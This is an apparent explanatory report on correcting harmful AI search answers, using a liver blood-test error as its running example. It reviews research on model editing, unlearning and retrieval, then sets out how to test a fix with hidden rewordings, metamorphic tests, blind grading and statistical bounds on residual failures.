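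GRACE can widen a radius when someone reports a nearby wording that needs the same answer. If two neighbouring questions need different answers, it shrinks both radii to half the distance between them. Widening works best when many errors share an answer. In one test, GRACE stored 1,000 edits under 137 keys. When Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected whole sentences in GPT-2 XL, 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys, because each correct sentence was different. Search answers are usually whole paragraphs, so an operator would probably get little benefit from shared keys.

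Hartvigsen and colleagues tested rewordings on T5, a question-answering model with only 60 million parameters. They used some rewordings of each question to make 3,000 edits and kept the rest for testing. Scores on the unused rewordings rose as the edits accumulated, and were higher with a larger radius. The choice of layer also mattered. At the deepest layer they tried, corrections made with a small radius did not carry over to other wordings at all.

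This test was easier than correcting a search error after a single complaint, because GRACE's edits already included other rewordings of the test questions. The results resemble what happens when a search operator collects many wordings of a question and stores a correction for each.

Because GRACE's corrections are narrow, an operator can inspect each one and delete it to restore the original behaviour. But a correction doesn't extend to related facts. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that changing the model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to Covid would not change its answer about the second-latest one.

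### The Mirage of Model Editing

Papers had often reported near-perfect results for knowledge editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models still gave the right answer when questioned in a more ordinary way. They assembled 19,249 questions, including 771 about health and medicine, from three existing collections, one of which came from real Google searches. GPT-4 wrote one rewording of each question.

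Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered wrongly, between 10,213 and 12,715 of them. They corrected one answer at a time, starting from the unedited model for every question.

The researchers compared six methods: GRACE, a refined version of ROME, MEMIT, FT-M, MEND and WISE. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers. FT-M trains the model further on the right answer. MEND uses a second network to predict how the weights should change. WISE keeps edited weights in a separate memory and decides for each question whether to use them. MEND didn't work with Llama-3, so they tested only five methods on that model.

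Across the models and methods, average success on the edited wording was 95.6% under the usual evaluation but 38.9% in realistic question answering. On the rewordings, the averages were 77.9% and 35.1%. The methods differed widely, as the results for Llama-2 show:

| Method | Edited wording, usual evaluation | Edited wording, realistic | Rewording, usual evaluation | Rewording, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
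| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 79.1% | 45.0% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 87.7% | 12.2% |

Under the usual evaluation, GRACE corrected the answers to 98.3% of the original questions but scored only 38.3% on the rewordings, as one would expect from its distance rule.

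### Why the usual scores were too high

Yang and colleagues found four faults in the usual evaluation and measured their effects on Llama-3 with 3,000 of the questions.

Researchers had generally tested an edited model with exactly the text they had used to edit it. Yang and colleagues added the instruction "Please answer the question" before the question and marked where the answer should go. GRACE's score fell from 99.8% to 41.2%, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%. GRACE often failed even though the question was not reworded, probably because the extra words moved the model's internal state outside the stored radius.

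The usual evaluation also used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it writes each new one. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but the model starts with "Albert". The test counts one mistake, then gives the model "Wilhelm" and asks for the next token. In ordinary use, the model would continue from "Albert" and probably name the wrong physicist. When Yang and colleagues let the models continue from their own words, with the instruction still in place, WISE's score fell from 83.8% to 59.2% and GRACE's from 41.2% to 3.6%.

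Another fault was that the evaluation cut every answer to the length of the correct one. Without the cut, edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. In one example, the correct answer was "April 1st", and the model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". When the models were allowed to stop by themselves, ROME's score fell from 78.3% to 55.6% and WISE's from 48.2% to 10.8%.

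The last fault was that the scoring gave partial credit for every matching token. When a language model graded the whole answer instead, MEMIT's score fell from 78.6% to 70.4%.

The realistic evaluation may be slightly harsh because its judge was instructed to reject answers that repeat themselves, even if the repeated fact is correct. A patient would still get the right range from such an answer. But a search company couldn't publish it, and an answer that adds a false sentence after a true one may still be harmful.

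### How much rewording itself mattered

The average realistic scores for the edited wording and the rewording differ by only 3.8 percentage points, so rewording doesn't seem to cause most of the failures. ROME was more sensitive to rewording. On Llama-2, its realistic score fell from 58.5% to 41.1%, a relative drop of about 30%, compared with only about 8% for FT-M.

These comparisons probably make the edits look more general than they were. Yang and colleagues chose questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly in their original wording, but the model may already have answered some of the rewordings correctly. This may help explain why GRACE scored 1.2% on the edited wording and 8.7% on rewordings with Llama-2, even though a stored correction should help more with the wording it came from. GRACE also scored higher on rewordings with the other two models.

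CounterFact, an older collection that Yang and colleagues also used, largely avoids this problem. Its edits teach models false statements to which they originally gave a low probability, so a model would seldom produce the new answer without the edit. In realistic question answering, average success on CounterFact roughly halved, from 55.7% for the edited wording to 28.3% for rewordings. On zsRE, another older collection, it fell only from 43.8% to 40.0%. CounterFact's rewordings may be harder, but its result is a good reason not to assume that edits carry over to other wordings as often as the 3.8-point gap on zsRE suggests.

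### What happens after a thousand edits

A search operator would have to correct many errors over time, and each edit can damage earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and then tested the models again. Success under realistic testing averaged 9.3% across all methods. FT-M averaged 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. With ROME, each of the three models answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly.

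FT-M kept many of its edits but damaged other knowledge. After the 1,000 edits, Llama-2 gave the expected answer to only 7.2% of unrelated questions, and Llama-3 to 0.4%. GRACE left all the unrelated answers unchanged but corrected only about 2% of the questions it was supposed to correct. None of the six methods made useful corrections at this scale without damaging other answers.

Making many edits at once did not solve the problem. In these tests on Llama-3, MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits at once and FT-M worked best when it made them one at a time, but neither reached 30%. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make five groups of 20 edits in turn, the first group worked well initially but lost much of its effect as they added the later groups.

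Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing on a much larger scale with a collection called WikiBigEdit. They built its 506,035 questions and answers from changes made between February and July 2024 to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then updated five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

The specialised editing methods ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, another such method, lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen to about what it was before any editing. Adding a small set of weights and training them in the ordinary way worked better than all three, particularly when Thede and colleagues blended each new set with the earlier ones.

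Retrieval did best. The researchers stored the new questions and answers and gave the model the two closest entries each time, without changing the model itself. It answered the stored questions almost perfectly and reworded ones with 78.64% accuracy. When a language model rewrote the questions in the style of a pirate, a detective or some other character, accuracy was 66.16%. One of the researchers, Hartvigsen, also led the work on GRACE.

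The comparison favours retrieving a checked correction over editing it into the model, but retrieval failed on about one in five reworded questions. Accuracy on older facts declined as the store grew, because more unrelated entries competed with the right one. When a question depended on two updated facts, the system retrieved both only 10% of the time. Answering with retrieval also took up to twice as long as answering without it, which matters for a search engine.

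### A method that protects other facts

AlphaEdit tries to prevent the damage that accumulates with repeated edits. Like ROME, it treats a layer as a table of keys and values. It then restricts each change so that it has no effect on a chosen set of other keys:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, because PK₀ = 0

K₀ holds the keys of the facts to protect, Δ is the proposed change, and P removes any part of Δ that would alter the output for those keys. The guarantee covers only the facts in K₀, at the layer that AlphaEdit edits.

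*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original tests on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion and GPT-2 XL. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the success rates on rewordings were between 93% and 96%, close to the original results. These rates look far better than any in the study by Yang and colleagues, but the test is easier to pass. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model that gives the new answer a 2% chance and the old one 1% passes, even if it would write something else.

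The edited models wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a possible fault in the program that generates the text, but replacing the program didn't solve the problem. They couldn't tell whether the editing had damaged the models or the code still had another fault. The high scores therefore don't show that a user would get a correct answer to the original question or a reworded one.

AlphaEdit also lost its effect as the edits accumulated. At 5,000 edits, all four models in this test had success rates of 48% or 49% on the edited wording and about the same on rewordings, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between the old and new answers. By 10,000 edits, the rate had recovered to 98% for GPT-J and partly recovered to 69% for Llama-3, but it had not recovered for GPT-2 XL or a smaller Llama model. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether GPT-J's recovery was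 real or an artefact of the evaluation.

The method didn't transfer reliably to newer designs either. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) scored 89% on rewordings, but Phi-3 (3.8 billion) scored about 50% and Gemma-2 (2 billion) about 48%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the internal structure of these two models breaks AlphaEdit's assumptions. By the end of the 10,000 edits, Llama-3's score on a reading comprehension test had also fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator would therefore have to test more than the corrected facts before releasing an edited model.

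### Training on reworded questions and stories

Some newer methods teach the model to apply a correction to many questions. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues tested one in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), using Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model considerably larger than those in the earlier tests.

One method starts by having a language model write a short story that puts the new fact in context. If McDonald's has a new chief executive, the story describes the appointment. The model being updated then writes questions that need the new fact as only one step, such as what slogan this person's company uses. One copy of the model answers with the story in front of it. A second copy, which usually sees only the question, is trained to give the same answers, so it has to learn the fact instead of reading it from the story.

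Gao and colleagues compared this with other methods on MQuAKE-CF, a collection of invented changes to facts. The table gives some of their results when the models answered without writing out their reasoning:

| Method | Edited wording | Rewording | Neighbouring facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 52.5% | 69.9% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 65.1% | 75.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 72.0% | 76.1% |
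| Ordinary training on reworded questions | 100% | 100% | 52.7% |
| Story and multi-step questions | 98.6% | 96.6% | 83.3% |

Using a larger model did not remove the problem, since ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit still lost about a quarter to a third of their success when the question was reworded. The story method lost almost none. Ordinary training on reworded questions, without any story, did even better on rewordings, which suggests that the improvement came from training on many wordings. But ordinary training also damaged neighbouring facts, and the model then got nearly half of them wrong.

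Stories and multi-step questions were more useful when someone asked about a consequence of the new fact. On a second collection, which described realistic changes such as new company heads, ROME answered 3.0% of the multi-step questions correctly, AlphaEdit 4.3%, ordinary training 86.5% and the story method 93.8%. When a question depended on two or three new facts, ordinary training fell to 36.5% and the story method to 71.9%.

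These results are encouraging, though Gao and colleagues were testing their own method, and short factual questions differ from searches about liver tests. The approach at least suits the missing warning better than ROME does. An operator could write a text explaining why ill people may have normal results, then train the model on questions such as "my LFTs are fine, can I cancel my scan?" The training questions should include abbreviations and clumsy searches, or the model may not learn to give the warning to someone who types "lft normal result".

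Fu and colleagues also train Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Falcon3 (10 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion) to reason with corrected facts. They report 89% success on rewordings after editing 20,000 to 30,000 facts, about 8 percentage points better than earlier methods.

The method, however, keeps those facts outside the model's weights. It trains the model once to work through a supplied fact step by step, then retrieves the closest corrected fact for each question. An operator can add corrections without further training, but a correction still fails on a reworded question if the search returns the wrong fact. The 89% is therefore better evidence for supplying corrections to a suitably trained model than for editing its knowledge.

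### Making a model forget

A simple method of unlearning is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. If q is a question and a is the unwanted answer, the loss is:

L(q) = −log P(a | q)

P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The loss is small when the answer is likely and large when it is unlikely. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the loss. Gradient ascent changes them to increase it:

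θ ← θ + η∇L(q)

Here θ is all the weights, η is the step size, and ∇L(q) is the direction in which the loss grows fastest. After each small step, the model should be less likely to give the unwanted answer to q.

The effect on a rewording q′ depends on how far the two questions rely on the same weights. For a small step, the loss for the same answer to q′ changes by approximately:

η ∇L(q) · ∇L(q′)

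If the two directions are similar, the model also becomes less likely to give the claim when the question is reworded. If they are at right angles, the claim's likelihood barely changes, and if they are opposite, it increases. The same calculation applies to correct answers, so a step that suppresses the male liver range for many wordings could also suppress correct statements about liver tests.

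Gradient ascent increases the model's loss on the unwanted answer, and this loss has no upper limit. If an operator keeps taking steps after the model has stopped giving that answer, the method keeps changing the weights and can ruin the model's ability to write. Operators need to stop before this happens, and they usually combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on material the model should keep.

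Gradient ascent also doesn't teach the model what to write instead. If the model stops giving one wrong range for a liver test, it may give another. Removing a statement also can't add a warning that was missing. Unlearning is better suited to an instruction to do something that is wrong for everyone, such as putting glue on pizza.

### Superficial and deep forgetting

Forgetting is superficial if the model stops stating a claim in answer to familiar questions but still states or uses it elsewhere, and deep if the claim also disappears from its answers to unfamiliar questions. An operator who trains the model to refuse the reported liver question could mistake the refusal for lost knowledge.

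Rewording a question can expose the most superficial edits. Multi-step questions can expose others because they may require the model to use the claim without stating it. Suppose the operator has tried to remove the claim that an ALT limit for men applies to everyone. A tester could ask, "My ALT is 45 and my husband's is 35. Should either of us see a doctor?" If the model still applies the men's limit to both results, the edit has not removed the claim, even if the model no longer states the limit.

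Testing a translated question is also useful, because a model that learned the same claim from English and German pages may keep much of the German version after being trained to forget the English one. An operator can ask "Welche Leberwerte sind normal?" with retrieval turned off, before and after the unlearning, to see whether the change carried over.

How deeply a model forgets a claim may also depend on how it learned it. If the claim appeared in the training data a few times in one form, the knowledge may depend on a few associations that gradient ascent can weaken. A popular medical myth may have appeared thousands of times, in different words and languages, alongside many related statements. More of this knowledge would probably survive the same amount of unlearning. Experiments that first teach a model invented facts and then remove them could therefore make unlearning look easier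 than it would be for an old error from the web.

Rewording a question does not always bring back knowledge a model has unlearned, and it didn't in the gated unlearning study by Turani and colleagues. But their method only withholds knowledge while the model answers, so the result doesn't show that gradient ascent would remove a widespread medical claim as thoroughly.

### What search can put back

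Even removing a fact completely from the model would not be enough to keep it out of an AI search answer, because the system can retrieve the same information from the web. Suppose the operator removes every trace of the male reference ranges for liver tests from the model's weights. If a patient then searches for "lft reference range" and the search returns an American page with those ranges, the model can still copy them into its summary.

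Editing a correct fact into the model might offer some protection, but only if the model gave its stored knowledge priority over the page. That is usually wrong for a search product, which relies on pages for anything that has changed since training. A model that overrides pages about liver tests might also override a newer, better guideline.

Changing the model helps most where retrieval contributes little. In the earlier invented example of 100 wordings, a fully successful edit would correct the 40 answers that came from stored knowledge, but the other 60 would still need a better page. The edit would also affect only the model the operator changed, so the operator might have to repeat and check it for AI Mode.

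The operator can measure an edit's effect by asking the old and new models the same reworded questions, first without any pages and then with the pages the search normally returns. If the false claim disappears in the first test but remains in the second, the edit worked and the error is now coming from the pages.

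## How to design a test of a fix

The same test works whether the fix blocks an answer, corrects a page, adds an instruction or edits the model, because the tester examines only the answers people would get. The tester collects reworded searches and closely related questions, runs them before and after the fix, and compares the results. Most of the work goes into choosing the searches and deciding beforehand what counts as a harmful answer.

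### Regression tests and metamorphic tests

A regression test is a stored test that programmers rerun after every change to check that old faults have not come back and nothing else has broken. When someone reports a fault, a programmer adds the input that caused it to the collection of tests. Kang and colleagues used 170 questions in this way for their geographic search system. For the liver error, the collection would include the two searches for which Google withdrew overviews and some related questions with sound answers.

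A stored test is easiest to mark when it has one right answer, but many paragraphs would be a good reply to "lft reference range". Software testers often lack a "test oracle", their term for any means of telling right output from wrong.

In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed checking how several outputs relate to each other instead. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns. Confirming that no shorter route exists is hard, but if every road works in both directions, the shortest route back must have the same length. If the program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong. A survey by Segura, Sánchez and colleagues traces metamorphic testing to this report, although testers of numerical programs had used similar relations earlier.

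Another example from Chen and colleagues resembles the problem of reworded searches. A program looks up a number in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and returns its position. Because of a small mistake in the code, it sometimes skips an entry. It correctly returns position 6 for 25 but fails to find 18 or 40, the numbers on either side. A test that used only 25 would miss the mistake, so Chen and colleagues recommended building new tests from the ones a program has passed. Likewise, a search that no longer returns the error after a fix is a good starting point for more searches.

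Researchers have used metamorphic tests on search engines for years. In one simple relation from *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), a search for "software" should return more results than a search for "software testing". Zhou, Xiang and Chen (2016) applied the method to Google, Bing, Chinese Bing and Baidu in *Metamorphic testing for software quality assessment*. Xiang (2024) describes seven measures of this kind and more than 50 million queries.

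A person has to decide whether two AI answers agree on the point that matters, whereas a program can count links. Choosing the relations also takes knowledge of the subject, which testers often lack, as *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) notes. For liver tests, the tester would need a clinician's help.

A metamorphic test can't detect an error that is the same in every answer. If "lft reference range" and the full question both return the men's figures without the warning, the answers agree and the system passes. Someone testing a fix already knows the harmful claim, so they can look for it in every answer, and also compare the answers to find faults that nobody has described yet.

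### Reproducing the failure and writing down the claim

The tester starts by running the reported search several times and saving each answer with its cited pages, the date, the country and the feature that produced it. If the harmful claim never appears in these runs, a later clean result can't show that the fix removed it. An operator that has to block a dangerous answer immediately can reproduce the failure afterwards on an internal copy with the block lifted.

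The next step is to turn the harmful claim into questions that a reviewer can answer with yes or no. For the liver searches, they could be:

1. Does the answer give figures for adult men without saying that they are for men?
2. Does it give a normal range without warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results?

An answer is harmful if the reviewer says yes to either question.

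Vague questions produce unreliable scores. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) had people and language models check the details in answers about natural hazards. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", a period that its sources did not mention. The human reviewers accepted this detail because the answer named a period. GPT-4o marked the criterion as not applicable because the period was too vague, and Qwen3-8B rejected the detail as unsupported. Across 50 answers, pairs of human reviewers agreed 92% of the time about hazards but only 52% about periods.

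"Does the answer falsely reassure the reader?" would probably cause similar disagreements. It is much easier to agree on whether the warning is there.

Once the claim is written down, the tester can list the kinds of search it probably covers, including wider cases such as the question about a woman of 70.

### Collecting rewordings and hiding some of them

The operator's search logs are the best source of rewordings because they contain what people really type. Searching the logs for similar words would miss rewordings such as "lft reference range", so the operator should also look for searches after which people opened the same pages about liver tests.

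An outside group, such as a charity, could instead show volunteers a sample printout of liver test results and ask what they would type into Google. It shouldn't show them the reported search first, because they would probably copy its wording.

Language models can write hundreds of rewordings in minutes, but these tend to be too tidy. Lunardi and colleagues told their model to keep questions as questions, complete sentence fragments and avoid negations. Those instructions suited exam questions, but in a test of a search engine they would rule out keyword searches like "lft reference range" as well as "liver results not normal what now". A tester should ask for abbreviations, misspellings and keywords, and use more than one model so that the test doesn't depend on one model's phrasing.

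Models may also refuse to reword some questions. The one that Lunardi and colleagues used refused 31 of nearly 53,000, typically because of explicit language. That share is tiny, but someone testing answers about overdoses or sexual health could lose many of the searches that matter most.

The tester should hide some of the rewordings from the people who build the fix. Otherwise the builders may adjust the fix, perhaps without meaning to, until it works for the searches they know will be tested. Something similar may have happened with language models and published exam questions. Lunardi and colleagues found that 28 of 34 models did worse on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, when the questions were reworded. They suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training. Scores seemed to drop more on older tests, which would fit this explanation, but the correlation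 was weak and could have been chance.

Hidden rewordings must differ enough from the known ones. If the builders have seen "lft reference range", "lft reference ranges" is too similar to test much. The tester can sort the rewordings into families, such as abbreviations, keyword searches and questions about one's own result, and hide some families completely. A hidden rewording also has to be replaced once the builders learn of it. The Guardian reported both "lft" searches to Google in January, so neither is hidden any longer.

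### Checking that the rewordings keep the meaning

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models protect a person or animal in little danger before an object that is about to be damaged. As a fairly strict check of whether the wording affected this choice, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword each of their 285 questions once.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently compared each rewording with its original. They judged whether the two versions had the same meaning and conditions, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed. Li and colleagues dropped a rewording if either model rejected it on any point, which left 262. They read 50 of those themselves and found no change of meaning.

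The check for a real change in wording is worth copying, because a rewording that only moves a comma will probably get the same answer as the original and make a fix look more general than it is. The requirement that rewordings be in natural English should be dropped, because a search like "lft reference range" would fail it. A person should also read the rejected rewordings, in case the models rejected one because they failed to recognize an abbreviation.

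GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the four models that Li and colleagues tested on the rewordings, so it may have approved the ones that were easy for it to interpret. None of the four models changed its choices by a statistically significant amount, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. For one of them, Jev 1.13, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −22 to +10 percentage points.

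Kang and colleagues had people review their original questions, but describe no such review for the 100 new versions of their simpler questions, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. The ranking of the systems changed completely. These are some of the scores for correctness, out of 100:

| System | Factual questions, original | Factual questions, new versions | Recommendations, original | Recommendations, new versions |
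|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GUIDE Smart Search | 91 | 62 | 76 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 71 | 60 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 74 | 43 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 64 | 48 | 71 |

I-GUIDE Smart Search, the researchers' own system, was well ahead on the original questions but behind all three general models on the new versions. The general models did not use search.

Kang and colleagues warn that Claude may have had an advantage on questions in its own style. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o also improved a great deal. The new versions of the questions may have been easier to answer without the system's catalogue, for instance because they required less exact details. If so, they were not pure rewordings, although they were supposed to keep the originals' intent.

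An operator that uses different rewordings before and after a fix could credit the fix with an improvement that came from easier questions. Using the same rewordings both times removes most of this risk. Even then, it is better for one model to write the rewordings and another to answer them, so Google shouldn't rely on Gemini alone to write tests for AI Overviews.

### Changes that should alter the answer

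A system that replied "ask your doctor" to every search about liver tests would pass any test made only of rewordings. To catch this, the tester also needs related questions that the fix should not affect, and some of them should differ by a single important fact from a search the fix is meant to cover.

Shomee and colleagues tested both kinds of change on 1,412 questions they generated about the danger that hurricanes, droughts and other hazards pose to infrastructure in the United States. They reworded the questions, which should leave the answers much the same, and also altered the hazard or the place, which should change the answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 both answered the reworded questions consistently, with average scores between 0.86 and 0.89. When the hazard or place changed, Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's. The researchers think this is because Gemini gave more generic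 advice.

Their score measures how alike two answers are overall, so it is too crude for testing a fix. Two long answers about liver tests could score as almost identical even if one lacks the warning.

Li and colleagues altered some of their questions to reverse the right choice. In one original question, a cat jumps down onto a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. In the altered version, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls towards a padded box. All the human raters chose to save the cup in the first scene and the cat in the second.

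Similar pairs could test a fix to answers about liver blood tests. Changing "is an ALT of 45 normal" to "is an ALT of 450 normal" should change the advice, and changing "for a man" to "for a woman" should change the figures. The tester can also replace "liver" with "kidney" to check that a new rule about liver tests doesn't affect other answers.

### Running the searches and grading the answers

An operator can run every search on the old and new versions of the system on the same day, alternating between them, so that a news story or a changed web page affects both sets of answers. Each search needs several runs on each version. Testing the old version twice, as Ning and Li did, also helps, because the difference between those two rounds shows how much the answers vary when nobody has changed anything.

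Chen and colleagues advise against tests that change a live system's data. Kang and colleagues' system, for example, ranks items partly by how often users click them, so a tester who opened the results could change later rankings. A tester should use a fresh browser and not open the results.

Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which ones come from the fixed system. Li and colleagues' main experiment is a useful example. Two language models labelled each answer without knowing which system had written it. A third settled most of their disagreements without seeing the earlier labels, a fourth decided 462 remaining cases, and people reviewed another 23. High agreement on one set of answers doesn't guarantee high agreement on another, since the first two models agreed on 99.3% of the answers from commercial services but only 84.1% of those from the Qwen models.

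The same graders should also judge the answers before and after the fix. When Li and colleagues tested their rewordings, they compared new answers with old ones that different models had graded, so the change of graders could have caused a small shift.

People need to check automatic graders too. Two researchers on Kang's team scored 50 answers by hand. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the automatic grader's agreement with their joint scores was 0.69 for completeness, 0.52 for correctness and only 0.25 for faithfulness (whether an answer is free of invented facts). The two researchers' agreement with each other was only about 0.3, which is another reason to ask graders for a simple yes or no.

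### Four outcomes instead of one score

Each run of a search in scope has one of three outcomes:

- **No answer:** the system shows no AI answer, or the answer declines to deal with the question.
- **Safe answer:** the system answers without the harmful claim or any other dangerous mistake.
- **Harmful answer:** the harmful claim is still there, or a new dangerous mistake has replaced it.

For neighbouring questions, the tester counts a fourth outcome, the loss of a sound answer. An answer counts as lost if it has disappeared or if the fix has made it worse.

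Getting no answer doesn't show that the error was repaired, even though the harmful claim is gone. The system may not have shown an overview for that search before the fix either, and blocking an answer leaves the cause of the claim in place.

Kang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their faithfulness score, which counted an honest "I don't have enough information" as fully faithful. A basic search system scored 88 for faithfulness on complex factual questions but only about 31 for correctness, because it often refused to answer or said little. When the researchers switched off parts of their own system to see what each contributed, faithfulness rose in nearly every case because the weakened system refused more often. They left faithfulness out of that comparison because it would have rewarded removing useful parts.

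Sometimes no answer is the best result. Kang and colleagues wrote 29 questions designed to get their system to make things up. When they removed the checks that made it decline such questions, its correctness fell by 6 points. A patient who sees no overview also avoids the harmful claim, at least from that source.

Two rates keep these effects apart. If N, S and H are the numbers of runs with no answer, a safe answer and a harmful answer, then:

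residual failure rate = H / (N + S + H)

harmful share of answers shown = H / (S + H)

A block can sharply reduce the residual failure rate, which measures how often a person who searches gets the harmful claim, without improving any of the remaining answers. The harmful share measures how good those remaining answers are.

### The liver searches as a worked example

Suppose an operator is choosing between two fixes for the liver error, a block and a repair. The block withholds overviews for searches that resemble a list of known rewordings. The repair gives the model a verified statement that includes the missing warning and ranges by age and sex. The tester has 20 rewordings that the builders have seen, 20 hidden from them and 20 neighbouring questions, and runs each five times. All the numbers in the table are invented.

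| Searches (100 runs each) | Outcome | Before | After the block | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rewordings | No answer | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Known rewordings | Safe answer | 10 | 0 | 75 |
| Known rewordings | Harmful answer | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| Hidden rewordings | No answer | 30 | 65 | 30 |
| Hidden rewordings | Safe answer | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Hidden rewordings | Harmful answer | 60 | 30 | 15 |
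| Neighbouring questions | Sound answer | 90 | 63 | 86 |

On the hidden rewordings, the block lets through 30 harmful answers and the repair lets through 15. A tester who tried only the known rewordings would choose the block, because it has no failures there and the repair has five.

Counting every result without the harmful claim as a success would give the block a score of 70% on the hidden rewordings, but 40% were already free of the claim before the fix. The block also left the share of harmful answers among those shown for hidden rewordings unchanged at 86% (60 of 70 before the fix, 30 of 35 after the block). The repair reduced that share to 21% (15 of 70).

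The block also loses 27 sound answers to neighbouring questions, compared with four for the repair. A loss of four could easily be ordinary variation, and a second round on the old system would help show whether it is.

The tester should then read the 15 answers that were still harmful after the repair. If they all come from three rewordings that produced a harmful answer every time, the system probably doesn't recognise those searches as about liver tests, and the operator can improve the matching. If they are spread across a dozen rewordings that usually produced safe answers, the model may be receiving the statement but sometimes leaving out the warning.

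Comparing pairs of answers can reveal faults that the table doesn't record. If the answers about an ALT of 45 and an ALT of 450 now open with the same sentence about patients with normal results, the fix has put that warning into an answer where it doesn't belong.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

According to Zhou, Sun and Chen, most research on the lack of test oracles takes the developer's or tester's point of view. *Metamorphic Testing for Software Quality Assessment* extends metamorphic testing to users, who can compare two searches without knowing the code.

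Outside testers have some advantages over the operator. They test the live product, including AI Mode, whereas the operator's internal copy may differ from what the public sees. They can also use rewordings the operator has never seen.

But they can't run the old version of the system, lift a block or keep the retrieved pages fixed, and they don't know how often people type each search. Large automated tests have also become harder. Xiang's 50 million queries would be difficult to repeat on Google now, if Nozzle is right that Google gives automated trackers faulty results.

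A charity that finds a harmful answer should save the answers to a few dozen rewordings of the question before it complains. Dated answers from early 2025, when the British Liver Trust noticed the liver problem, would have provided a baseline for the January 2026 results.

The charity could then send Google half of the rewordings and use the rest to check the fix. It can still describe the harmful claim in full, which is what Google needs for a proper repair, and hand over the remaining searches after the first check. These steps address the concern that it is wrong to hold back searches known to mislead patients.

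For outsiders to judge a fix without repeating the whole test, the operator would have to publish:

- the harmful claim, in the words its graders used;
- what it changed and when, and in which countries, languages and features;
- how many rewordings it tested, where they came from, how it checked them and how many the builders had seen;
- the number of runs with each of the four outcomes, before and after the fix;
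- a sample of the saved answers, and any rewordings it no longer needs to hide;
- the date on which it will review any block.

Rare searches from the logs can identify the people who made them, so the operator should publish only common ones or give totals. Published examples of harmful answers could also end up in new overviews, as the news article about glue on pizza did, so the operator would have to exclude those pages from its own retrieval. Google might object that describing a block helps people get round it. This is a serious concern when people want dangerous instructions, but a patient looking up a blood test has no reason to evade a safety measure.

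An operator that won't publish these details could let an independent reviewer use an internal copy of the system. The reviewer could turn off the block, run the old and new versions side by side, and try rewordings the builders haven't seen.

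## How many rewordings to test, and how often to repeat the test

If a tester tries 59 rewordings after a fix and none returns the harmful claim, the failure rate could still be almost 5%. To get that upper limit below 1%, the tester needs 299 searches without the harmful claim, and more if the rewordings resemble each other or the grader makes mistakes.

### What a clean result rules out

Let r be the residual failure rate. If the tester picks searches independently and at random, each one has a chance of 1 − r of being clean, and all n are clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

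(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is roughly 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same bound for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. They warn doctors not to infer from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

The table converts the bound into a number of harmful answers, using an invented figure of 100,000 searches a day within the scope of the error.

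| Clean searches | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful answers a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10 |

If TechCrunch tried ten independent wordings on 11 January 2026, overviews could still have been appearing for a quarter of all rewordings even though it saw none.

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. Requiring zero failures also rejects many good fixes. A fix that fails 0.5% of the time would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 searches without a failure. An operator could allow one failure in 299, which raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

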